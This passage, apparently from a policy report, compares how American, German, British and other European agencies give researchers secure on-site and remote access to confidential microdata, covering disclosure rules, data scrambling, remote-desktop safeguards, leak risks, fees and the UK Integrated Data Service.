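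When a project combines data from several agencies, each agency must check the files. The Census Bureau goes first if its data are involved, and passes the files on only if they meet its own rules. The other agencies must then review every request, even one that doesn't use their data. The Census Bureau estimates that a typical review of these projects takes about four weeks, and warns that the additional agencies will probably add to that. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the six weeks it advises for projects that use only its data. A team with data from two or three agencies should probably treat six weeks as the minimum.

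### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the use of random noise in official statistics. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) requires the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to protect their figures by making them less detailed, for example by rounding or grouping them, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. If the ban applied to the research centres, it would remove the usual way of releasing estimates for small places.

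The order does not appear to apply to outside researchers, because it covers statistics that the two agencies themselves disseminate. The Census Bureau's August post *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that an outside researcher's report from an FSRDC may still use other methods if it carries a disclaimer that the views are the author's own. The centres already required this disclaimer on every paper and presentation, so most researchers do not need to change anything.

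The status of joint projects was less certain at first. After a meeting with the Bureau's leaders on 2 August, Hart (2026) reported in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the leaders were still reviewing projects that directly involve Census staff. The Census Bureau's post, last revised on 17 August, also exempts employees' own working papers, journal articles and conference presentations if they carry the disclaimer. This probably covers most papers that staff write with outsiders, although the post does not mention joint projects.

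The order could still affect researchers indirectly. The centres refuse to release a table cell for business data if the Bureau has already withheld it from its own tables. If the Bureau now withholds more cells because it cannot add noise, researchers will not be able to publish them either. The Disclosure Review Board, which decides researchers' most difficult requests, also has to put the order into practice. Neither effect has yet shown up in published figures.

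If more researchers turn to the centres because public files are less detailed, those at smaller institutions may struggle to gain access. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that data users worry about the cost of access and the practical difficulties for such institutions.

### Trained models and AI assistants

The output rules suit tables and regressions much better than machine-learning models. Some models contain records from their training data. A nearest-neighbour model, for instance, predicts by looking up the most similar cases, so it has to keep a copy of the data. A decision tree may have a branch that ends in a single firm, and large neural networks can memorise some of their training examples. The FSRDC's 2023 rules have sections on summary statistics, statistical models, graphs and programs, but none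 on machine-learning models. If reviewers counted every parameter as an estimate, a neural network with a million parameters would exceed the 5,000 limit 200 times over, and would need a sample of 30 million people to meet the 30-to-1 ratio. A researcher would have a much better chance of releasing a few measures of how well the model predicts.

Researchers can't use online AI coding assistants at the terminals, which have no internet connection. The software that the Census Bureau listed in September 2025 did not include an assistant that runs inside the system. Researchers can ask an assistant for code at home and have the administrator load it, as with any other program, but they have to describe the problem without using anything they learned from the confidential data. The Bureau forbids them to put uncleared results into an email from memory, and the same reasoning would rule out typing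 them into a chatbot.

### Rooms in Germany and Britain

At the IAB in Germany, by contrast, researchers use the rooms mainly to get to know the data and develop their programs, and they cannot release any results they produce there. According to the FDZ's *On-site visits*, they must submit the finished programs to an online system called JoSuA, which runs them again. Staff then review the new output and release it through the same system.

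This takes more effort because the whole set of programs has to run from start to finish without an error, but it guarantees that the submitted code produces the published results. At an American centre, the researcher supplies both the code and the output, and reviewers check mainly for confidentiality. TRACE's *Federal Research Data Centers*, part of a project on making research computing easier to verify, proposes something close to the German method for the FSRDCs. The system would copy a researcher's programs to a separate area, run them on data that nobody could alter, and add a digital signature to the output.

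German visits also need more preparation. Researchers make an appointment, and the centre cannot grant every request because it has few guest workstations. They must send their programs and any outside data for review at least three business days ahead. Outside data must be aggregate figures, such as regional unemployment rates. The centre has limited staff and, according to the FDZ's *Manuals for Remote Data Access and On-Site Use*, well over 1,000 users, so it asks visitors to send only new or changed programs. The FDZ still recommends a visit or a remote desktop session before a researcher first uses JoSuA, because the data are complex and much easier to prepare when the researcher can see them.

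Researchers can work with the IAB's German records at its headquarters in Nuremberg or at guarded workstations at partner institutions in Germany and abroad. Booking arrangements vary by site. American records are harder to access from abroad because the Census Bureau admits only researchers who have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years.

Britain has safe rooms that work much like the American centres, and a smaller alternative called a SafePod. This is a prefabricated room for one researcher at a time, with a controlled door, a camera and a terminal connected to the data owner's servers. Universities host the pods, so they can offer secure access without setting aside a room for a full research centre. Several data owners can share one pod.

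## Access from an office or home by remote desktop

A remote desktop keeps the records on the agency's servers, as a physical enclave does, but the agency doesn't control the room where the researcher works. It can't see whether a flatmate is reading over the researcher's shoulder or somebody is filming the screen, and it can't be certain that the person at the keyboard is the one it vetted.

Agencies protect records accessed by remote desktop in different ways. The US Census Bureau shows researchers the same records at home as in its centres, but it vets the researchers heavily and inspects their homes. Germany's official research data centres alter the records before providing remote access and do not allow access from home.

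### Working from home in the United States

The Census Bureau's February 2026 handbook describes remote access as available to "some researchers, for some projects". The bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, last revised in April 2025, sets out the conditions. A project qualifies only if all its datasets do, and each agency that supplies data to the centres decides whether to take part.

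| Remote access through the FSRDCs | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Census Bureau (for most of its data, including data mixed with federal tax information); Bureau of Economic Analysis; National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics |
| Refused | Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS); National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS); Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality; Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration; Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; the Federal Reserve Board's Microeconomic Surveys Unit |

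A team that adds a single BLS survey to a dozen eligible Census files must therefore do all of that project's work in a centre. The couples study in the earlier calendar needed only decennial census and American Community Survey records, so it would probably qualify for remote access. Even when a project qualifies, the Bureau may approve only some members of the team.

Before working remotely, researchers new to the network must obtain Special Sworn Status, collect a badge in person, attend an orientation and begin their first project in a physical centre. They then take a course on remote work with their RDC administrator, who checks that they understand the rules.

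Each researcher chooses one workspace at home and signs an agreement that it meets the Census Bureau's requirements. The administrator inspects it by video at least once a year. If the researcher moves, the Bureau suspends remote access until it has approved the new workspace. The scheme covers only private homes, which excludes hotel rooms and, apparently, the researcher's university office. The Bureau also forbids researchers to work on their projects from overseas under any circumstances.

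At home, researchers connect from their own computer instead of a thin client. The Census Bureau allows no other device in the room, not even a phone, although the handbook lets researchers keep a phone with them in a centre. The stricter rule at home is probably meant to make up for the lack of security cameras, but nobody is there to enforce it.

Working from home saves travel but does not shorten the official process. Mary Campbell, who directs the centre at Texas A&M University, said in the *Project Update Webinar* (2024) from America's DataHub that every step from application to release is the same. A project finishes sooner only if the researcher gets more done, for example by working every week instead of visiting the centre once a month. Mike Castro of the FSRDC programme said researchers reported large gains in productivity, but the programme still needed to measure them. He also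 thought people working at home might miss out on what they learn from others in the centre.

Prospective users clearly prefer online access to in-person access. Castro (2024), in *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, presented a survey of 360 people at universities, nonprofit organisations and state and local governments. On a five-point scale of usefulness, academics gave online access an average of 4.9 and in-person access 3.3. The gap is wide, though the figures may not represent all potential users because the researchers recruited by email and through existing networks.

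### American agencies that insist on the office

BLS and NCHS do not allow remote access through the FSRDCs, but both run their own remote desktops. Researchers using these must work on their employer's premises, which is the reverse of the Census Bureau's rule on location.

BLS does not allow researchers to connect to its *Virtual Data Enclave (VDE)* from homes or student residences. The researcher's institution must provide a fixed internet address, if possible one that belongs to a single approved room, so that BLS can tell where each connection comes from. If the institution can't tie the address to one room, the researcher must use a desktop computer that stays in the approved room.

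A private office or a library carrel with a door is enough for data that show a respondent's state, county or metropolitan area. For census tracts, ZIP codes and school surveys, the researcher needs a locked room and the institution must log who enters. One arrangement BLS suggests is a carrel with a single key, which a librarian keeps and users sign in and out. The enclave lists six datasets, all from the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth. They are probably the same six that BLS kept open when it suspended access to the rest of its data in July 2025.

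NCHS approved its enclave in April 2022. It inspects researchers' workplaces and signs a data use agreement with their employer. Users do not need the background investigation that the FSRDCs require. *NCHS Virtual Data Enclave (VDE) Project Overview* (Russell, 2022) lists this as a benefit because it lowers the cost to researchers and could attract more of them. Without the investigation, NCHS gives up some control over who uses the data, in addition to some control over the room where they work.

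When the enclave began, NCHS had paid for ten virtual machines, so at most ten people could work at once. Russell (2024), in *NCHS Virtual Data Enclave (VDE)*, reported five active projects in March 2024, all run by federal employees, and planned to identify outside researchers by late spring.

### Why German researchers see altered data

German researchers had asked for remote desktops for years. *Access to confidential data* (Dummert, 2026) lists the drawbacks of the older access routes at the IAB: visitors had to travel, programs took a long time to run, and people who used remote execution couldn't see the data. German survey archives already offered remote desktops, but official statistics and social security records are subject to stricter laws.

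Two providers, the IAB's FDZ and the joint service of the federal and state statistical offices, have now found a way to offer remote desktop access from an office or home. The joint service's remote desktop went into regular operation on 1 January 2025. Vom Berge and colleagues, who work at the institutions involved, explain that both providers had to design their systems around a distinction between two kinds of anonymity.

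Data are **formally anonymous** when they contain no names, addresses or similar identifiers but are otherwise unchanged. The five invented business records in the first section are formally anonymous, although anyone in the district could recognise the cement works.

Data are **factually anonymous** when linking a record to a person or firm is possible but would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. Whether a file meets this standard depends partly on its contents and partly on who can use it, where they work, what else they know and what they have promised in a contract. The same file could therefore be factually anonymous on an agency's locked-down server but not on a university's hard drive.

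The Federal Statistics Act allows the statistical offices to transmit factually anonymous records to research institutions, but it allows access to formally anonymous records only inside specially secured areas. Under the prevailing legal opinion, viewing data on a screen counts as transmitting them, so the statistical offices can't show formally anonymous records in a university office.

Neither of the two possible ways around this works well. According to a legal commentary that vom Berge and colleagues cite, it is doubtful that a "secured area" could include a remote connection, and the connection would at least have to be equivalent to being physically present. That requirement would defeat the purpose of working remotely.

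The IAB's records come under social law, which in theory permits transmitting data that are not anonymous at all. But each applicant would have to justify the need in a joint review by the IAB and the Federal Ministry of Labour, and the IAB would have to tailor the data to that one project. An FDZ is meant to offer the same documented files to many projects, so it could not routinely work this way.

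### Coarser records at the statistical offices

The statistical offices remove detail from the data before putting them on the remote desktop. Researchers can publish results from this version directly, after the usual output check. By mid-2026 the offices offered two datasets in this form, both among their five most popular: hospital cases for 2008 to 2023, and the microcensus (an annual survey of 1% of German households) from 2018 onwards.

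| Dataset | Visit or remote execution | Remote desktop | Licensed file sent to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cases | 78 variables | 47 variables; location only by federal state; hospitals under pseudonyms; ages capped at 90 | Not offered |
| Microcensus | Full sample with the finest local codes | Full sample; about 150 regions | A subsample; 16 federal states |

The microcensus illustrates the trade-off between where researchers work and how much detail they see. When the file stays on their servers, the offices can include every household in the sample and show about nine times as many regions as in the version they send out. These regions have around 500,000 inhabitants each. Remote users still can't see the codes for labour market regions, types of municipality and urban or rural areas, which researchers can use on site.

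The loss is greater for the hospital data. A study of what happens to patients when their nearest hospital closes would need much more precise location data than the federal state. The researchers would still have to travel or use remote execution.

The offices have decided for now not to offer their main business files by remote desktop, because they would have to remove so much information that the files would be useless for many research questions. Preparing each dataset also takes considerable work, so the offices add new ones according to demand.

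### Scrambled records at the IAB

The IAB keeps the structure of its files and scrambles only the most sensitive columns. Researchers develop their programs on the scrambled version, and the IAB then runs them on the real data.

The affected columns are the detailed industry code, the district of the workplace, the person's district of residence and employment agency district, nationality, detailed occupation and month of birth. For most of them, the IAB shuffles the values at random among records that share a broader category, so a workplace in one Bavarian district might receive the code of another Bavarian district but never one in Hesse. These invented workplaces show the effect:

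| Workplace in Bavaria | Real district | District on the screen | Average daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Munich | Nuremberg | €160 |
| B | Nuremberg | Augsburg | €110 |
| C | Augsburg | Munich | €100 |
| D | Munich | Munich | €150 |

The average for Bavaria is €130 in both versions, because no workplace has left the state. But the researcher sees an average of €125 for Munich, where the actual average is €155. An onlooker who knows that a certain factory is in Nuremberg can't find it by looking for Nuremberg on the screen.

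The IAB takes account of a workplace's size when it shuffles the data, so that a large plant is less likely to end up with an industry code typical of very small firms. It also tries to roughly preserve the relationship between where commuters live and where they work. Researchers receive the sensitive columns only if they justify needing them. Otherwise they get broader versions, such as the federal state or the year of birth, which the IAB leaves unaltered.

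To get publishable results, researchers upload their programs to JoSuA, the system that also processes programs from on-site visits. The scrambled and real data have the same variable names and file structure, and JoSuA switches to the real data automatically. Nobody can publish results from the scrambled data by mistake, because JoSuA is the only way to get results out. Researchers can preview the results from the real data before asking staff for a full check. An automatic check screens the preview, and researchers may not copy or photograph it.

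This method preserves much more detail in the final results than the statistical offices' coarsening. Vom Berge and colleagues say that even a custom-made coarse file could not support studies of where people choose to live and work, or of how industries cluster. A researcher can do both with the IAB's real district codes. But if wages in one district look strange on the remote desktop during development, the researcher can't tell whether the cause is a coding error or the shuffling, and may have to visit a guest workstation to find out. Researchers must also use the statistical package Stata, because JoSuA does not yet run anything else.

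The IAB offers four administrative datasets this way: work histories, a panel of workplaces, linked records of employers and employees, and the histories of people who receive basic income support. The same shuffling should work for nearly all its other administrative data. Surveys are harder because their questions change, so staff would have to design new protection for each survey and revise it after every wave.

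### Who may look at a German screen

The German files count as factually anonymous partly because the data are altered and partly because researchers must work on their institution's premises, on computers that it supervises. They can't connect from home, even with a work laptop. The IAB accepts only institutions in Germany, while the statistical offices accept institutions throughout the European Union.

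The institution must agree to a list of minimum security measures. Researchers must lock the screen or minimise the window if anyone else might see it, and the institution can help by providing privacy filters, partitions or single offices. If the institution breaks the contract, it may receive a warning or lose access temporarily or permanently. It may also have to pay a penalty if the breach was deliberate or grossly negligent. These sanctions give the institution a reason to supervise its staff.

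Both centres require a password and a one-time code, and log what users do with files. The statistical offices also use software that blocks screenshots, video streaming and programs that record keystrokes. The software displays the user's account name and login time at five places on the screen, so that staff can trace a photograph of the screen to the user.

Researchers hope that a planned federal research data law will let the centres show formally anonymous records remotely. In June 2026, vom Berge and colleagues did not yet know what the bill would contain or whether it would pass.

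### Offices and homes in Britain

ONS leaves the data as they are and restricts the places where researchers may use them. ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service* gives every dataset one of three levels, according to its owner's wishes:

- **Level 1:** a safe room, SafePod or SafePoint (a secure room in existing office space) only.
- **Level 2:** also the researcher's office, if the employer has a connection agreement with ONS.
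- **Level 3:** also the researcher's home, if the agreement covers it.

The strictest dataset sets the level for the whole project, as in the American scheme. The employer's status can then restrict access further. If a project has nine datasets at level 3 and one at level 2, its researchers may work in their offices but not at home. If their university has no agreement with ONS, they must book a secure room.

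At home, researchers must use their employer's device and secure network, and may connect only from the address they have registered with ONS. They may use a phone only to receive login codes. ONS never allows access from outside the UK.

Home access began as a temporary measure during the pandemic. ONS had already started to connect approved organisations' offices, and it let their researchers work from home when the safe rooms closed. In a 2022 newsletter, ONS reported that home access had "operated successfully for more than two years" and made it permanent where data owners agreed. ONS announced the closure of the London safe room in the same newsletter.

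The change helped people much more if their employers had agreements. In *Home and remote access*, a review for Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, Ritchie (2024) found that the closure had greatly reduced the options in London and that SafePods could be booked up weeks in advance. ONS's early application form was needlessly complicated for universities, but Ritchie attributed most of the remaining delay to the universities.

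### Longer experience in Europe

France's CASD tried to reproduce some of the controls of a physical enclave in the researcher's office. Its staff visited similar services abroad and, according to CASD, rejected software-only access because they considered it unsafe, invasive, expensive and hard to install. They instead built a separate terminal, the SD-Box. Researchers log in with a smart card and a fingerprint, and CASD says they cannot export data files.

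Requiring a fingerprint makes an account much harder to lend than requiring only a password. With a dedicated terminal, CASD also does not have to rely on every university to keep its computers free of malware. But the terminal can't prevent a colleague from looking at the screen. CASD also has an interest in presenting its own product as the safer choice.

The Dutch system has moved towards ordinary computers and fewer restrictions on where people work. According to Scherpenzeel, Statistics Netherlands (CBS) opened a small on-site service in 1994 and has offered remote access since 2006, including to researchers abroad. At first, the computer used for remote access had to be in a lockable room. The University of Twente, for example, had a dedicated facility in one of its buildings.

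In 2017, after a pilot, CBS dropped the requirement for a lockable room and let researchers log in from any secure workplace with a personal token. Radboud University's *Remote access CBS Microdata* lists the other changes: researchers could work from home if nobody else could see the screen, they had to take a digital test, and those who had followed the output rules could receive later results under embargo before CBS had checked them.

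Under CBS's *Remote Access Sanctioning Policy*, lending a token or failing to report its loss is a minor breach. The researcher's supervisor receives a warning letter, and the whole project can lose the right to later checks for up to six months. This shared penalty gives colleagues a reason to watch one another, which may help when no administrator is present.

In 2021 CBS tightened its criteria for remote access, which almost 200 organisations were using by then. But it did not bring back the requirement for a locked room, and its 2024 catalogue still allowed research at any secure workplace.

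The sdcTools text *Remote access issues*, part of a handbook on protecting statistical data, describes how Denmark and Sweden connected researchers' computers to protected servers with Citrix, a commercial product that businesses use for remote work. The German statistical offices now use the same product. The Nordic systems show that the German delay had little to do with technology.

### Does losing the room make a leak more likely?

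NCHS makes the most direct case against remote access. In 2022 Russell told the agency's scientific advisers that its enclave carried a higher risk of disclosure than a research data centre, because a contract could forbid certain behaviour but staff were less able to monitor it.

A vetted researcher can memorise a striking figure at home or in a room with a security camera, but filming the screen is much easier in an empty house. A deliberate leak through a remote desktop is therefore not limited to a few remembered numbers. If the screen shows 40 records and the researcher scrolls to a new page every second, an hour of film would capture 144,000 records.

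Most of the safeguards that replace a secure room only partly prevent other people from seeing the data or researchers from copying it. Logs might show that somebody scrolled through records for an hour, but they can't show whether a spouse was reading the screen. Watermarks make it risky to share a photograph of the screen, though researchers can still copy figures by hand. An agency that inspects a researcher's workspace by video each year can confirm that it has a door, but not that the researcher closes it.

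Checks on a researcher's location can be unreliable. Ritchie explains that many researchers connect to the data service through a computer at their university. The service receives only the university's internet address, so it can't tell whether the researcher is on campus, at home or abroad. If researchers connect directly, the service receives their own addresses, but limiting access to an approved list of addresses becomes harder. BLS avoids the problem by restricting connections to a specific room, which it can do only because it doesn't allow people to work from home.

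Altering the data is the only substitute that limits what an onlooker or a thief can learn after all the others have failed, but it is also the only one that makes the data less useful.

The British evidence favours remote access but is weaker than its supporters suggest. Ritchie interviewed staff at secure facilities in 2022 and talked to users and data professionals during a longer review. Nobody had a negative view of home working, and the facilities had no reports of risks to confidentiality. ONS argued that extra commitments from employers offset the greater risk of somebody working in an unsuitable place. But Ritchie found that the organisations that had changed their policies had not published an explicit account of how the risks had shifted, and ONS had not yet set out its position in a risk review.

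A lack of reported leaks is reassuring only if leaks usually come to light. Suppose 1,000 people work from home for a year and nobody reports a leak. If every leak would have been noticed, the true rate is unlikely to be above about three per 1,000 people a year, but if only one in ten would have been noticed, it could be as high as 30. A glance at a screen over someone's shoulder leaves no trace, so the facilities' experience is better evidence about large leaks than small ones.

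The Dutch experience is longer and supports the same conclusion. CBS has offered remote access for two decades and has allowed home working since 2017. If home working had caused a serious leak, CBS would probably have required researchers to work in a locked room again. This evidence is indirect and does not show how often people break the rules.

Remote access may also reduce risk by giving attackers fewer released outputs to combine. Ritchie found that researchers working from home asked for fewer outputs, since they could discuss unfinished results by sharing screens with accredited colleagues instead of having the results released. But a researcher could also use screen sharing to show the data to somebody without accreditation. The British centres that offered remote desktops all allowed screen sharing in 2022 but had no formal policy on it, an approach Ritchie describes as "don't ask,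 don't tell".

He recommends making home working the default at accredited British facilities and requiring data owners to justify stricter rules with evidence. But the tax authority and Northern Ireland's statistics agency still required visits to a secure room, and the Scottish Government intended to require them again.

Ritchie also doubts that limiting researchers to one registered address works well. It prevents a visiting academic from using a secure connection at another university, and researchers may ignore a rule that seems excessive. He would rather ban public places and public Wi-Fi and let researchers judge whether other locations are suitable. That sounds more practical, but he has no data on how well people follow either kind of rule. ONS and the Census Bureau still require a single approved address.

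## What the facilities cost and who pays

The price researchers pay for access can be very different from the cost of providing it. Economists at the University of Pennsylvania use the FSRDC on their campus free of charge, while a visitor from a university outside its consortium can expect to pay thousands of dollars a year to use the same terminals. In the United States, the host institution bears much of the cost of the room, the RDC administrator and the output checks. Public funds support the British and German facilities, and the French, Dutch and Danish services charge their users.

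### Hosting an American centre

In its 2017 guidelines, the Census Bureau estimated what a host would pay it over a new centre's first five years.

| Payment to the Census Bureau over five years | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Output checks | $84,000 | $84,000 |
| Infrastructure | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| RDC administrator | $221,937 | $666,020 |
| Total | $455,937 | $900,020 |
| Average per year | $91,187 | $180,004 |

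The two totals differ only in the cost of the administrator, who is a half-time doctoral student in the low estimate and a full-time employee in the high one. Because the Bureau adds overheads, an administrator with a salary of $72,168 costs the host $125,663 in the first year.

The cheaper option shifts some of the cost to other parts of the university. The Bureau expects a student administrator to be as well off as a research or teaching assistant, so the university usually has to cover tuition and health insurance. Cornell's tuition was $20,800 a year in 2013. By waiving it for five years, the university would give up more than $100,000, which the estimate does not include.

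Both estimates also leave out building work, rent, utilities and the centre's executive director, who is typically a professor with a reduced teaching load. The Bureau puts the cost of preparing a site at from a few hundred dollars to "many thousands", depending on how much of the security specification the room already meets.

In 1998, when the Bureau invited universities to propose new centres, it estimated the running cost at $250,000 a year, or roughly $375,000 in 2017 prices. That is about twice the high estimate from 2017, but the 1998 figure also covered space and headquarters support, so the difference does not show that centres became cheaper. A host today would probably pay more than the 2017 estimate because federal salaries, which make up much of the bill, have risen since then.

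A new host has to show that it can cover its share for at least three years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has offered up to $100,000 a year for three years to help centres start, but a host can't use an NSF grant for its payments to the Census Bureau. The Bureau says that one federal agency would then be funding another, which would bypass Congress's power to set their budgets. The grant can help with the host's own expenses, but the host must pay the administrator's salary from other funds.

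An existing centre can also open a branch up to 250 miles away. The Bureau estimates that a branch costs only $32,000 less than a main centre over five years, because it still needs an administrator and the same security. A branch within 50 miles may share the main centre's administrator, which would save much more. Otherwise a branch mainly saves on researchers' travel, which is why several centres built one, according to the Census Bureau's *Research Data Center Partner Institutions*.

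### What American researchers pay

The host decides whether to charge for using the room. Some hosts give their own researchers free access and charge everyone else, some exempt only graduate students, and some form a consortium whose members each get a quota of free places. *Data Access Fees*, the Pennsylvania centre's (PFSRDC's) price page, describes $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year as the customary charge at FSRDCs. Pennsylvania's own researchers pay nothing, and other institutions can join the consortium.

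A centre with ten projects would pay the Census Bureau about $9,000 to $18,000 per project each year, so the customary fee would cover these payments in most centres of that size. The host may still not make a profit, because it also has to pay for the room and the director.

However, most centres do not charge everyone the fee. If six of the ten projects belong to the host's researchers, who pay nothing, and the other four pay $17,500 each, the centre takes in $70,000. That covers between 39% and 77% of its payments to the Bureau, and the university pays the rest.

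The payments also change little with the number of users. With only five projects, they would come to $18,000 to $36,000 per project. A centre therefore has a strong financial reason to recruit more projects or consortium members, even though more projects mean more output checks.

The agencies that own the data may charge separately. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*, last revised in November 2025, sets out their policies:

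| Agency | Charge to the researcher |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau | None directly; hosts reimburse it and may pass on the cost |
| National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) | At least $3,000 per project, and possibly $1,800 for each application for Special Sworn Status |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | A flat fee for each year of access |
| National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics | None for the data, though the $1,800 and the host's fee may apply |

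A team of two new researchers using NCHS data for three years could pay $6,600 in agency charges. If they came from outside a consortium and paid the customary room fee, they would owe another $45,000 to $60,000. A similar team at a member university might pay only the $6,600.

Agency charges are small enough for many research grants to cover. The room fee is a much bigger obstacle, particularly for a doctoral student whose university has no centre. The fee depends on the student's university rather than on the quality or public value of the project.

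### Free access in Germany and public funding in Britain

The IAB's FDZ charges no user fees. Dummert (2026), in *Meet-the-Data kompakt*, reported 25 staff, about 1,400 data users, more than 650 projects and about 440 approved applications a year. That is about 26 projects per staff member, although the staff also prepare datasets and do their own research.

The centre can keep its costs down partly because many users never need a guest workstation. They download a licensed file or send programs for remote execution, and the automated system does much of the work that an American administrator would do. The scarce resources are the workstations and staff time for checking programs and results.

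Because the centre charges nothing, a student with a suitable question can use the same data as a well-funded institute. But without a fee to discourage low-value requests, the centre has to limit demand through its subject rule, bookings and waiting times. A researcher in another city still has to pay for travel when a project needs a visit.

In Britain, the public research programme ADR UK (Administrative Data Research UK) has directly funded the development and expansion of the SRS since 2018, according to its *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025). The service had the equivalent of 66 full-time staff in July 2025, according to ONS's reply to a freedom of information request, *FOI reference* (2025).

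If each of these posts costs £60,000 a year including overheads, which is an assumption rather than an ONS figure, the staff cost roughly £4 million a year. Dividing this by the 868 projects that ONS counted a year later gives about £4,600 per project, excluding computers and software.

Public funding spares small universities a large annual bill but makes the service dependent on its funders' priorities. Scotland has moved towards charging users. Research Data Scotland's *RAS Approval Pathway pricing* describes a price increase in April 2025. The increase was meant to make charges cover the full cost of supplying data and to make every project help pay for running the Scottish National Safe Haven, the country's secure research environment.

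### Priced access in France, the Netherlands and Denmark

France's CASD charges for subscriptions based on the number of access terminals, the number of users and the computing power they need. Its *Quotation simulator* has a separate category for students and doctoral researchers. The first subscription must last 12 months and renewals normally at least six, so a researcher who needs another month to answer a reviewer's question usually can't buy just that month.

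In a sample order from CASD, a one-year project with two users, starting in August 2018, cost €2,723 after a doctoral discount of €222. The basic monthly charge rose from €132 to €203 during the project, so these amounts are a poor guide to today's prices.

CASD has kept growing while charging for access. CASD (2025) reported 1,956 active user accounts in May 2025, 9% more than in 2024, and 1,417 terminals in operation, an increase of 14%. These figures don't measure how many people the price deterred.

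The Dutch tariffs are much more detailed. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) sets its rates at cost price because it is a non-profit organisation. Its brochure for 2026, Statistics Netherlands' *Our data Your research*, works through the bill for a two-year project with three new researchers, ten dataset topics and five output checks:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the project | Fixed charge | €1,955 |
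| Adding the data | 10 topics × €196 | €1,960 |
| Authorising researchers | 3 × €407 | €1,221 |
| Monthly support for the data | 10 topics × €19 × 24 months | €4,560 |
| Monthly support for researchers | 3 × €147 × 24 months | €10,584 |
| Output checks | 5 × €280 | €1,400 |
| Total | | €21,680 |

A three-month project with one researcher, two topics and one output check costs €3,589. The total is low, but the monthly cost is nearly €1,200, compared with about €900 for the larger project, because the fixed charges are spread over fewer months.

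These tariffs also encourage researchers to use less staff time. Checking a regular output costs €280 when the researcher follows the required format and €380 otherwise. A team that releases only what it needs saves money and gives an attacker fewer results to combine. An American team that pays a flat annual fee doesn't have this financial incentive, although it still faces the limit on the number of estimates.

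The monthly charges discourage teams from keeping unused projects open. The three researchers in the example pay €631 a month for support but can freeze the project for €82 a month while they write or teach. Teams at a free facility have no financial reason to freeze an inactive project.

Charging cost price disadvantages the poorest users, who pay the same as everyone else unless another body helps them. ODISSEI, a consortium of Dutch research organisations, has offered its members grants for six CBS projects and lets them add early-career researchers to existing projects free of charge. Researchers at non-member organisations still pay the full tariff.

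Statistics Denmark, by contrast, charges existing projects mainly for the hours its staff spend on approval and data preparation. Its *Prices and price agreements* gives the example of a project that uses five registers on population, education, income and employment. The work takes nine hours at the 2026 public rate of DKK 1,674, a total of DKK 15,066 (about €2,000). A more complicated health project takes 25 hours and costs DKK 41,850, before any charge for processing records supplied by the health authority.

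New projects pay a lower hourly rate of DKK 1,100, but they also pay DKK 4,400 a year for each data package and DKK 700 a year for each unit of project access. A public institution that keeps two packages for five years will pay DKK 44,000 for the packages alone. Like the Dutch monthly charges, these annual fees give teams a reason to finish, but they also make it more expensive to run a study that follows people over many years.

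Private institutions pay about a quarter more than public ones, because a Danish body that coordinates register research subsidizes the public rate. Even with this subsidy, the public hourly rate rose from DKK 1,050 in 2018 to DKK 1,607 in 2019. Statistics Denmark has to balance its income and expenditure over ten years, so a surplus or deficit in one year affects what later users pay. A researcher with a fixed grant for a long project bears some of the risk that the price will change.

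The Dutch and Danish services recover their costs while charging many projects far less than the customary American fee. Their users connect from their own workplaces, so the agencies don't need a guarded room and an administrator on each of dozens of campuses. The comparison is inexact because the Danish example covers preparing the data but not years of use, and the American fee covers a desk as well as access.

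### The Integrated Data Service

While the SRS was growing, ONS spent more than £200 million on a programme meant to replace it. The Integrated Data Service would use cloud computing and bring together data from across government. *Launch of new cross-government Integrated Data Service (BETA)* (Pritchard, 2021) announced the service's first stage on 5 October 2021. ONS intended it for analysts in central government and the devolved administrations as well as outside researchers.

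ONS originally planned to close the SRS in March 2024. But in March 2023 the new service did not meet the government's standard for a public test version, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Integrated Data Service beta assessment* (2023). ADR UK's *ONS releases important update about the transition* then reported that ONS needed more time and would run both services for longer.

The new service received accreditation under the Digital Economy Act in September 2023, and ONS set new transition dates in March 2024. ADR UK's *ONS Secure Research Service announces dates for the transition* gives 30 September 2024 as the last day for the SRS to accept new projects and March 2026 as the deadline for moving existing ones.

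ONS withdrew those dates within months. After reviewing the new service in June 2024, it announced in *An important update about the transition from the SRS to the IDS* that it would set a closing date only once the replacement could meet SRS users' needs. By then, ONS had given researchers planning multi-year projects two timetables for the move, which never took place.

On 15 July 2025 ONS abandoned the plan. ONS's *Important update on the future of the Secure Research Service (SRS)* confirmed that the SRS would continue indefinitely and that the Integrated Data Service would not accept new applications for external research. The Integrated Data Service's website had closed by 3 October.

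The programme spent £223.7 million of its £240.8 million budget for the five financial years to March 2025, according to ONS. In July 2025 the service had 29 live projects. It had hosted 205 analysts in total, of whom 105 worked for ONS, 80 for other government departments and 20 outside government.

The spending comes to more than £1 million per user, but this overstates the cost of giving them access because much of the money went into infrastructure that ONS also uses for other work. The UK Statistics Authority's *Programme Delivery*, a chapter of Robert Devereux's June 2025 review of ONS, found that ONS had used "substantial sums" from the programme for more general technology and data costs, with the Treasury's approval. The programme also produced linked datasets that let ONS study, for example, how different kinds of surgery affect patients' return to work.

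Devereux found that the benefits were very low relative to the cost and that few government analysts outside ONS used the service. The business case had relied partly on an urgent need to replace the SRS, but the SRS was still running alongside the new service.

In an April 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords, Sir Ian Diamond, then National Statistician, blamed the programme's "red" rating, the worst in the government's system for major projects, mainly on the difficulty of getting other departments' permission to use their data. He argued that the infrastructure was ready and the annual cost of the service was now low. Parallel Parliament's *Office for National Statistics* (2025) reproduces the letter.

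Devereux's findings help explain why permission was so hard to get. Several people inside and outside ONS told him that the programme had initially taken a "high handed" approach, demanding data and playing down other departments' concerns about security. A better computer system could not fix this, because the departments could still decline to share their data.

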